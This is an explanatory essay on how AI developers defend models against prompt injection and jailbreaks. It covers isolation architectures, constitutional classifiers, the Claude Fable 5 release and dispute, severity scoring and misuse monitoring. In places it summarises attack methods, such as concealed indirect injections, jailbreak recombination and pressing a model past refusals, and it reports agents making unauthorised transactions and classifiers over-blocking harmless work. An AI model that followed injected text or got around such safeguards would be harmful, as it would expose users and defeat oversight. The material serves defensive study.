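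An automated attacker's reward also limits which attacks it learns to find. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues, 2026) notes that most automated attackers learn from a model that detects offensive or criminal content. Such an attacker may learn only to provoke swearing, even if the detector can recognise other harms, and it gets little reward for making a model leak data or produce malicious code. GPT-Red's goals include both, but its developers write that it has had less training on images, long conversations and jailbreaks. They add that people may find scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red has not.

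New attackers can also find weaknesses that the developers' own attackers missed. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Against Agent*, built a system that collects successful strategies in a library and applies them to models it has never attacked. With around ten queries per test, it succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro 76.2% of the time on one benchmark and 86.7% on another, even though Google DeepMind had used adversarial training in developing Gemini 2.5. Against GPT-5.1, it succeeded 61.9% and 53.3% of the time. Both models are from 2025, so these rates are weak evidence about the newest models.

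Attacks in real use can fill some of these gaps, but only if somebody notices them. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, studied concealed attacks, in which the agent carries out the harmful action and then gives the user a normal-looking final answer. Most users see only that answer, so they don't know there was an attack to report.

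Developers mostly present the loop as a way to make attacks harder. OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection, like online scams, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Shi and colleagues think that training alone will not solve it, because nobody can list every possible attack. By July 2026 OpenAI's researchers were more hopeful. They still called robustness far from solved, but expected each more robust model to help train a stronger attacker, whose attacks would improve the next model.

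### Limiting what injected text can do

The alternative is to assume that some injections will succeed and restrict what the agent can do afterwards. Atlas has a logged-out mode in which the agent browses without access to the user's accounts. An injected instruction to send an email from the user's account then fails even if the agent tries to follow it. The agent also can't do legitimate tasks that require an account.

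Atlas also asks for confirmation before certain actions, such as purchases. This protects the user only if the agent stops to ask and the user reads the question. In OpenAI's tests of agents on ambiguous office tasks, which did not focus on injections, instructions about when to ask for approval reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4% and Astra's from 6.8% to 4.3%. Some unauthorised transactions still occurred because the model had to follow the instructions for them to work.

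CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, moves this responsibility out of the model. Shi and colleagues describe it as an architecture that treats the model as an untrusted component and aims to defeat injections by design. An agent built on this principle could handle the earlier request to summarise email as follows:

1. A planning model sees the user's request but none of the messages. It writes a fixed plan to fetch the unread email, summarise it and show the summary.
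2. Ordinary software carries out the plan and keeps a record of which data came from outside.
3. A second model reads the messages and writes the summary. It has no tools, so it can only return text.
4. If a plan includes sending data or changing something, the software first checks the action against rules that the model cannot alter.

The stranger's sentence can't add the Friday lunch to the calendar, because the plan has no calendar step and the model that reads the sentence has no calendar tool. This is true however the sentence is worded, so the defender does not have to predict the wording. The guarantee depends on the software and its rules, which people can inspect, not on how the model responds to text it has never seen.

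Like any plan fixed in advance, this design makes the agent less flexible. If the user asks the agent to do whatever a colleague's email requests, the software must refuse, ask the user to approve each step, or let outside text choose the actions, which brings back the original weakness. People who are frequently asked for approval also learn to click "yes" without reading. Somebody also has to write the rules, and rules that are too strict block legitimate work.

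Some attacks work without adding any action to the plan. The stranger's email could persuade the second model to write a false summary, which the software would deliver as planned. If the user asks the agent to pay an attached invoice, the plan already includes a payment, and a forged invoice can supply the wrong account number without containing any instruction. A rule that allows payments only to approved accounts would stop this, but the developers would have to think of that rule in advance. Training the model to recognise suspicious content may help in such cases, which is one reason Shi and colleagues recommend combining the two approaches.

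## Misuse filters around a public model: Claude Fable 5 in 2026

Misuse classifiers are separate models that check the requests and answers of a public AI model and block those they classify as harmful. Anthropic put unusually strict ones around Claude Fable 5, which it released on June 9, 2026. Three days later the US government restricted access to the model because researchers at Amazon had found a way past its safeguards, and Anthropic withdrew it from all users. Fable 5 returned on July 1 with a new classifier, which according to Anthropic blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless requests more often. In November the company said it had paused general releases of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improve.

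### How constitutional classifiers work

Anthropic published its method for building such filters, called constitutional classifiers, in January 2025. It works as follows:

1. People write a constitution, a set of rules in ordinary language that describes which content to block and which to allow. In Anthropic's example, the rules allow recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas.
2. A language model writes many requests and answers of both kinds.
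3. Programs produce variations of these, for example by translating them or rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks.
4. The developers train one classifier to recognise harmful requests and another to recognise harmful answers. They also use a large collection of ordinary conversations to keep down false alarms.

The input classifier checks a request before the model answers. The output classifier checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway. An attacker therefore needs a request that passes the input classifier, gets the model to comply, and leads to an answer that passes the output classifier.

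Developers still have to foresee which content is dangerous, but they depend less on predicting how attackers will disguise a request, because the output classifier checks the model's answer. Circuit breakers relied on a similar idea. If developers find a gap in the rules, they can rewrite the rules, generate new examples and retrain the classifiers without changing the main model.

The filters are mainly meant to stop universal jailbreaks, methods that reliably get detailed answers to the vast majority of harmful questions in a field. Making a weapon takes many steps, so a single leaked answer helps an attacker much less than a method that works for every step.

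### Attacks on the early versions

Before publishing the method, Anthropic invited outsiders to attack a prototype, and 183 researchers took part, according to NeuronFeed's *Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers block 95% of AI jailbreak attempts*. They spent an estimated 3,000 hours on ten forbidden questions without finding a universal jailbreak. However, the prototype refused far too many harmless requests to be usable.

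Anthropic then built a more permissive version and tested it on 10,000 attack prompts written by a language model. The classifiers cut the share of attacks that succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86% to 4.4%. The set of attacks was fixed, however, and Nasr and colleagues' later re-test of four detectors showed that such results can mean little once an attacker adapts.

People who could adapt did better. In February 2025 Anthropic opened a version to the public for a week and challenged them to get it to answer eight forbidden questions. Of 339 participants, four succeeded on all eight, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

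Testers from the US and British governments also found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes this as a reason to rework the safeguards' design as well as block that method. Xander Davies, whose team tests models for most of the leading developers, reports in his talk *State of Jailbreaks* that the team had broken every frontier model it tested. But the attacks had become much harder to find where developers had worked on their safeguards.

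### A cheaper successor

The 2025 system increased computation by 23% and refused 0.38% of real traffic, according to *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026). Most of the refused requests were presumably harmless.

The successor described in that paper judges each answer together with the conversation that led to it, because an answer can look harmless on its own. Checking every exchange this way would be expensive, so a cheap classifier screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to a stronger one. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* compares this to referring a case to a manager. Suppose that the cheap check adds 0.5% to the cost of running the model, the strong one adds 25%, and 2% of exchanges need both. The average extra cost is then

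$$0.5\%+0.02\times 25\%=1\%.$$

The first check, which takes little compute, can be set to flag too much, since a false alarm at that stage only uses some extra computing time and the user still gets an answer. But if the first check misses an attack, the stronger check never runs on it.

To save more computation, the researchers added a probe, a small classifier that reads the main model's activations. The probe computes the score $w\cdot h+b$, where $h$ is the list of activations and the weights $w$ and constant $b$ are learned from examples. The model already computes $h$ to write its answer, so the probe adds very little work. The complete system refused 0.05% of real traffic, about an eighth of the earlier rate, and used a fortieth of the computation needed to run the strong check on everything. Google DeepMind also uses filters that start with a probe, according to *AI Safety at the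 Frontier* (2026).

### The release of Fable 5

Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model on June 9. Fable 5 was available to everyone, while Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Because Fable 5 has the same underlying model, its safeguards had to keep the public from using those abilities.

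When a classifier blocked a request to Fable 5, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered it instead. Anthropic, the US and British governments and several private organisations had attacked the safeguards for thousands of hours before the release without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic still said at the launch that making any model fully resistant is probably impossible.

Within days, some users complained that the filters were too strict, while others claimed to have got past them. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* says the filters are almost certainly stricter than those of any other frontier model. It also reports a backlash against Anthropic for making answers worse, without telling users, when they asked for help with training frontier language models. The company soon changed this separate restriction, and now openly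 passes such requests to Opus 4.8.

A well-known jailbreaker called Pliny the Liberator claimed to have "liberated" Fable 5. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic replied that some of the published answers did not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information that was already public. Pliny had persuaded the model to continue after it refused, which is possible with nearly all language models, but had not defeated the separate classifiers that guard against the worst harms. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) was more critical and concluded that the restriction on cyberattacks had failed within days.

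Pliny and Anthropic were using different tests. Pliny showed that the model would produce output its developer had prohibited, which meets the usual definition of a jailbreak. Anthropic counted only answers that would give real help with a dangerous task.

### Export controls and the argument over them

The US government's order arrived on the evening of June 12. It barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those in the United States and those who worked for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

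The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the government's letter gave no details of its security concern.

Anthropic considered the finding narrow. In its tests, several less capable models, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could write the same demonstration, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5. The company argued that if governments recalled a model over every narrow jailbreak, no developer could release a new one. Some security experts also thought the report described normal defensive work. One of them, Katie Moussouris, called the behaviour "the model working as intended" in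 an article in *The Atlantic* that Willison (2026) quotes.

The government's caution is defensible. Anthropic describes the underlying model as uniquely dangerous without safeguards, and the Amazon researchers had shown that the safeguards did not hold everywhere. Tests with weaker models show that the vulnerabilities in the report were not hard to find, but nobody could call the bypass harmless before investigating what the same technique would have found in other software. However, that investigation might not have required withdrawing the model from all users, and Anthropic objected that the government had followed no transparent process.

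Anthropic, Amazon and the government reviewed the evidence together over the next two weeks. On June 26 the government allowed a group of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it lifted the controls on Fable 5.

### What the new classifier blocks

Anthropic trained the new classifier specifically on the behaviour in the Amazon report. The company says the classifier stops the technique in over 99% of cases, and that the few answers that get through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. According to Anthropic, the government's testers agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, also reports a drawback, that the classifier blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

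The 99% figure is for a known attack, after the classifier had been trained against it. KataGo also rarely lost to the original cyclic attack once its developer had trained it against that attack, but it then lost to variations. Anthropic has not published a success rate for attackers who adapted the Amazon technique to the new classifier.

An attacker with a 1% chance of success per attempt would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts. But a user who triggers a classifier dozens of times is easy to notice. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to look for such patterns.

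### The safety margin

Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories. It prohibits some outright, such as writing ransomware or sabotaging a water supply. High-risk dual-use work, such as breaking into a network to test its defences, is legitimate if the owner has agreed, but Fable 5 blocks it because the classifier can't check for that agreement. Low-risk dual-use work includes finding vulnerabilities that other models could also find. The last category is benign work such as debugging.

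Anthropic wants to stop Fable 5 from finding vulnerabilities that no other widely available model could find, but to let it find easier ones. This distinction is especially hard to make because nobody knows how hard a vulnerability is to find until somebody has found it, so the request alone is often not enough to decide whether to block it.

Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, rather than trying to place the boundary exactly. It calls these requests the safety margin, and made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

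Suppose, for illustration, that a classifier gives every request a danger score and blocks those above a threshold. The scores of harmless and harmful requests follow separate bell curves, with means of 0 and 4 respectively and a standard deviation of 1 each. A jailbreak disguises a harmful request, which lowers its score. The table compares a threshold of 2.5 with a more cautious one of 1.5.

| | Threshold 2.5 | Threshold 1.5 |
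|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests that the classifier blocks | 0.6% | 6.7% |
| Harmful requests that it misses | 6.7% | 0.6% |
| Missed if a disguise lowers scores by 1 | 30.9% | 6.7% |
| Missed if a disguise lowers scores by 3 | 93.3% | 69.1% |

At the lower threshold, the classifier misses no more harmful requests under the weak disguise than it missed at 2.5 with no disguise. Lowering the threshold helps much less against the strong disguise, which still gets most harmful requests through.

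The tradeoff depends on how rare harmful requests are. If 100 of every million requests are harmful, the lower threshold catches about six more of them and blocks about 60,000 more harmless ones, or about 10,000 for each additional harmful request caught. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much damage one missed request could do.

Anthropic argues that the margin also makes most jailbreaks harmless. A minor jailbreak gets through a request that the classifier would have blocked only as a precaution, and Anthropic places all the bypasses of Fable 5 reported by the end of June in this group. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a class of them. On this view, the Amazon researchers got requests in the margin past the classifier but obtained nothing it was meant to withhold.

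### Fewer false alarms in biology

A better classifier can reduce false alarms without letting more harmful requests through. In the example, if training raised the mean score of harmful requests from 4 to 5, a threshold of 2.5 would block 0.6% of harmless requests and miss 0.6% of harmful ones.

Claude Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked, because Anthropic judged that the model could give real help to someone developing a biological weapon. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company rewrote the classifier's constitution with advice from experts, covering harmless uses in more detail, then generated new training data and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, this cut the number of biology requests that Fable 5 passed to a weaker model by about 85%.

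Ordinary questions about symptoms and lab results now mostly reach Fable 5. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still do not, so professional biologists cannot use the model for much of their work. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier would still generally block harmful and dual-use requests, but its announcement gives no figures for missed requests or resistance to jailbreaks. Nobody can tell from the 85% figure alone how much of the gain came from more accurate classification and how much from a smaller safety margin.

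It is often impossible to tell from the text of a dual-use request whether a vaccine researcher or a weapon maker wrote it. Anthropic therefore also wants to offer verified professionals a less restricted version. This moves part of the decision from the classifier to an identity check, which attackers need different methods to defeat.

### Grading a jailbreak

The dispute in June was partly about the severity of jailbreaks, which the industry had no common scale to measure. Anthropic has since proposed a scale for cybersecurity, with advice from Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It scores a jailbreak on four questions.

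| Criterion | What raises the score |
|---|---|
| Capability gain | the attacker can do things that existing tools, including other AI models, do not allow |
| Breadth | the same technique works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | it works on the first or second try, with little skill in using language models |
| Discoverability | the technique is already public or easy to find |

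The sum gives a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers may raise the calculated level, for example if the problem has no quick fix, but may not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the level is CJS-0 regardless of the other answers.

Anthropic illustrates that rule with Log4Shell, a severe vulnerability in widely used software. A jailbreak that led a model to find it just before it became public in December 2021 would have been serious. The same jailbreak today would rate CJS-0, because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

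By this standard, the Amazon finding as Anthropic describes it would rate at or near the bottom of the scale, because weaker models could do the same. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result when it proposed the criteria, but they are still sensible, because a government deciding on a recall needs to know what an attacker gains. However, a jailbreak's severity rating falls when a competitor releases an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, even though the total danger has grown.

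### Responding after the first few attacks

Training a new classifier after an attack is an example of what Alwin Peng and colleagues called rapid response in *Rapid Response: Mitigating LLM Jailbreaks with a Few Examples* (2024). They suggested that developers plan to block a whole class of jailbreaks soon after seeing a handful of cases, since nobody has managed to block every jailbreak in advance.

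All five methods start by having a language model write many variants of an observed jailbreak. The best method then trains an input classifier on these variants. With one example of each jailbreak strategy, it cut the success rate by a factor of more than 240 for attacks of the same kind and more than 15 for attacks that differed from the examples. If 48% of attacks had succeeded before, less than 0.2% and 3.2% would succeed afterward.

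Like adversarial training, rapid response protects less well against attacks that differ from the examples. It also does not protect the first victims, and it works only if the developer learns of the attack.

In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue that companies often don't learn of jailbreaks they could usually fix, because researchers have no safe and reliable way to report them. Software security solved a similar problem decades ago with agreed rules for reporting flaws. Anthropic now runs a programme in which researchers can submit possible cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5, and is setting up a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock.

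### Claude assesses its own conversations

*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that Anthropic has used since June to find misuse that goes unreported because nobody outside the conversation knows about it. After each answer, the program adds a short instruction for Claude to assess the conversation. The assessment covers whether the request was potentially harmful, what kind of harm it involved, whether Claude refused, and how urgently a person should look at it, with a one-sentence explanation.

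The method takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation and stored the intermediate results, so it only has to process one more instruction and generate a few more tokens. Developers also need to foresee less than they would with an ordinary classifier, since they do not have to train a separate model on examples of each kind of misuse. Zhang and colleagues report that the method revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed.

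On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier judged potentially harmful and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. These figures measure agreement with another AI system, so they don't count misuse that both missed. A 1% false-positive rate also produces many false alarms when misuse is rare. If the stronger classifier would flag 1,000 conversations in a million, self-assessment would find 780 of them and raise nearly 10,000 false alarms. The priority score lets reviewers start with the worst cases.

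Self-assessment comes after the answer, so it can't prevent the first harmful reply. O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, also objects that the model has to report on its own answer with the jailbreak still in its context, whereas a separate filter is at least isolated from the jailbreak. An attacker who adapts to self-assessment could try to influence both the answer and the report. O'Shei expects companies to use it alongside controls that the model cannot override, and Anthropic describes it as one layer among several.

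### Automated attacks and bug bounties

Anthropic also runs a bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find jailbreaks. In February 2026 it set a goal of building an internal method that would find at least as much as its hundreds of bounty participants combined. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it reached this goal on October 6, nearly three months early.

The comparison used the bounties Anthropic ran on its biological weapons classifiers between April 20 and September 11. Anthropic's automated system did better than the human participants in 23 of 24 tests within 48 hours, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic outperforms humans in 23 of 24 safety tests* (2026). In Nasr and colleagues' re-test a year earlier, people had done better than automated search.

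A developer can run such a system on each new classifier before release, while a bounty takes months and tests a version already in use. The result covers only biology classifiers, though, and the measure was the total value of the findings. People may still find kinds of attack that the system misses, in which case the developer needs both the system and a bounty.

### Where the filters were not running

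An attacker does not need a jailbreak on a platform where the filters are off. Anthropic first deployed a model with classifiers against biological weapons in May 2025, and its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) argued that the safeguards met the company's standard. But until April 2026 the classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and compare the model's answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that about 50,000 people had this access and produced around 133 million exchanges. Outside companies had vetted these people, often poorly. Months of red-teaming the classifiers could not have revealed this gap, because the problem was where Anthropic had installed them.

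The record of actual misuse is more encouraging but hard to interpret. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers notable cases that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. None involved Fable or Mythos-class models, apart from one case of illicit distillation, which means training another model on a model's answers to copy its abilities. The filters may have worked, but Fable 5 was on general release for only about two of those months, the report covers only misuse that Anthropic noticed, and attackers could use less protected models instead.

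### How other developers compare

In July 2026, FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests AI systems, compared the safeguards of four leading models. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the researchers broke known jailbreaks into building blocks, had a program recombine them, and ran several hundred thousand prompts under the same conditions for each model. They counted an attack as universal if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field, and estimated how much an attacker with their tools would have to spend to find one.

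| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | none found, over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none found, over $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | under $300 |
| Grok 4.5 | $58 for all fields, $24 for cybersecurity alone |

A better attack can only lower these figures, as with Tseng and colleagues' measure for Go programs. FAR.AI calls its estimates optimistic because they assume an attacker with little skill. For some models, expert knowledge multiplied the number of universal jailbreaks by about ten. The attacks recombined known techniques, so the test provides little evidence of how Fable 5 would fare against a new technique. Anthropic and OpenAI have both released newer models since July.

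The test shows that much of the difference between developers is unrelated to unforeseen attacks. Every weakness that FAR.AI found belongs to a known class, and other companies already use defences against it. Some of the successful attacks used parts that anyone could find online in about 15 minutes.

In *Security Stress Test*, an earlier FAR.AI study, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model with openly available weights. The model refused every harmful request they made directly. But three simple attacks succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every field tested, and the model's answers remained nearly as capable as usual. One attack was a jailbreak posted on social media for the previous model, DeepSeek-V3.2. It worked every time without changes and took about 15 minutes to set up.

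DeepSeek could have trained against that jailbreak before releasing the new model. It can still filter requests to its own service, but it cannot add a filter to copies of the weights that people run on their own computers. Anthropic could answer the Amazon report with a new classifier because every request to Fable 5 passes through systems it controls. Rapid response, self-assessment and monitoring also depend on that control.

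### The pause in November

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on November 30, 2026, that the company had recently paused general releases of new frontier models. He explained that the misuse classifiers "were not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The company had also limited its own employees' use of one frontier model while it tested the model further and strengthened its monitoring.

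In the same essay, Amodei announced a separate delay of at least six weeks in training the next model. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the delay was meant to improve security and alignment, and that no particular incident prompted it.

Classifiers that were good enough for one model may not be good enough for a more capable one, even if they catch the same share of harmful requests, because each missed request does more damage. Anthropic could lower the threshold again, as it did for Fable 5, but this would cause more false alarms, and users have already complained about the current ones. To release a more capable model without either problem, it needs classifiers that are better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.
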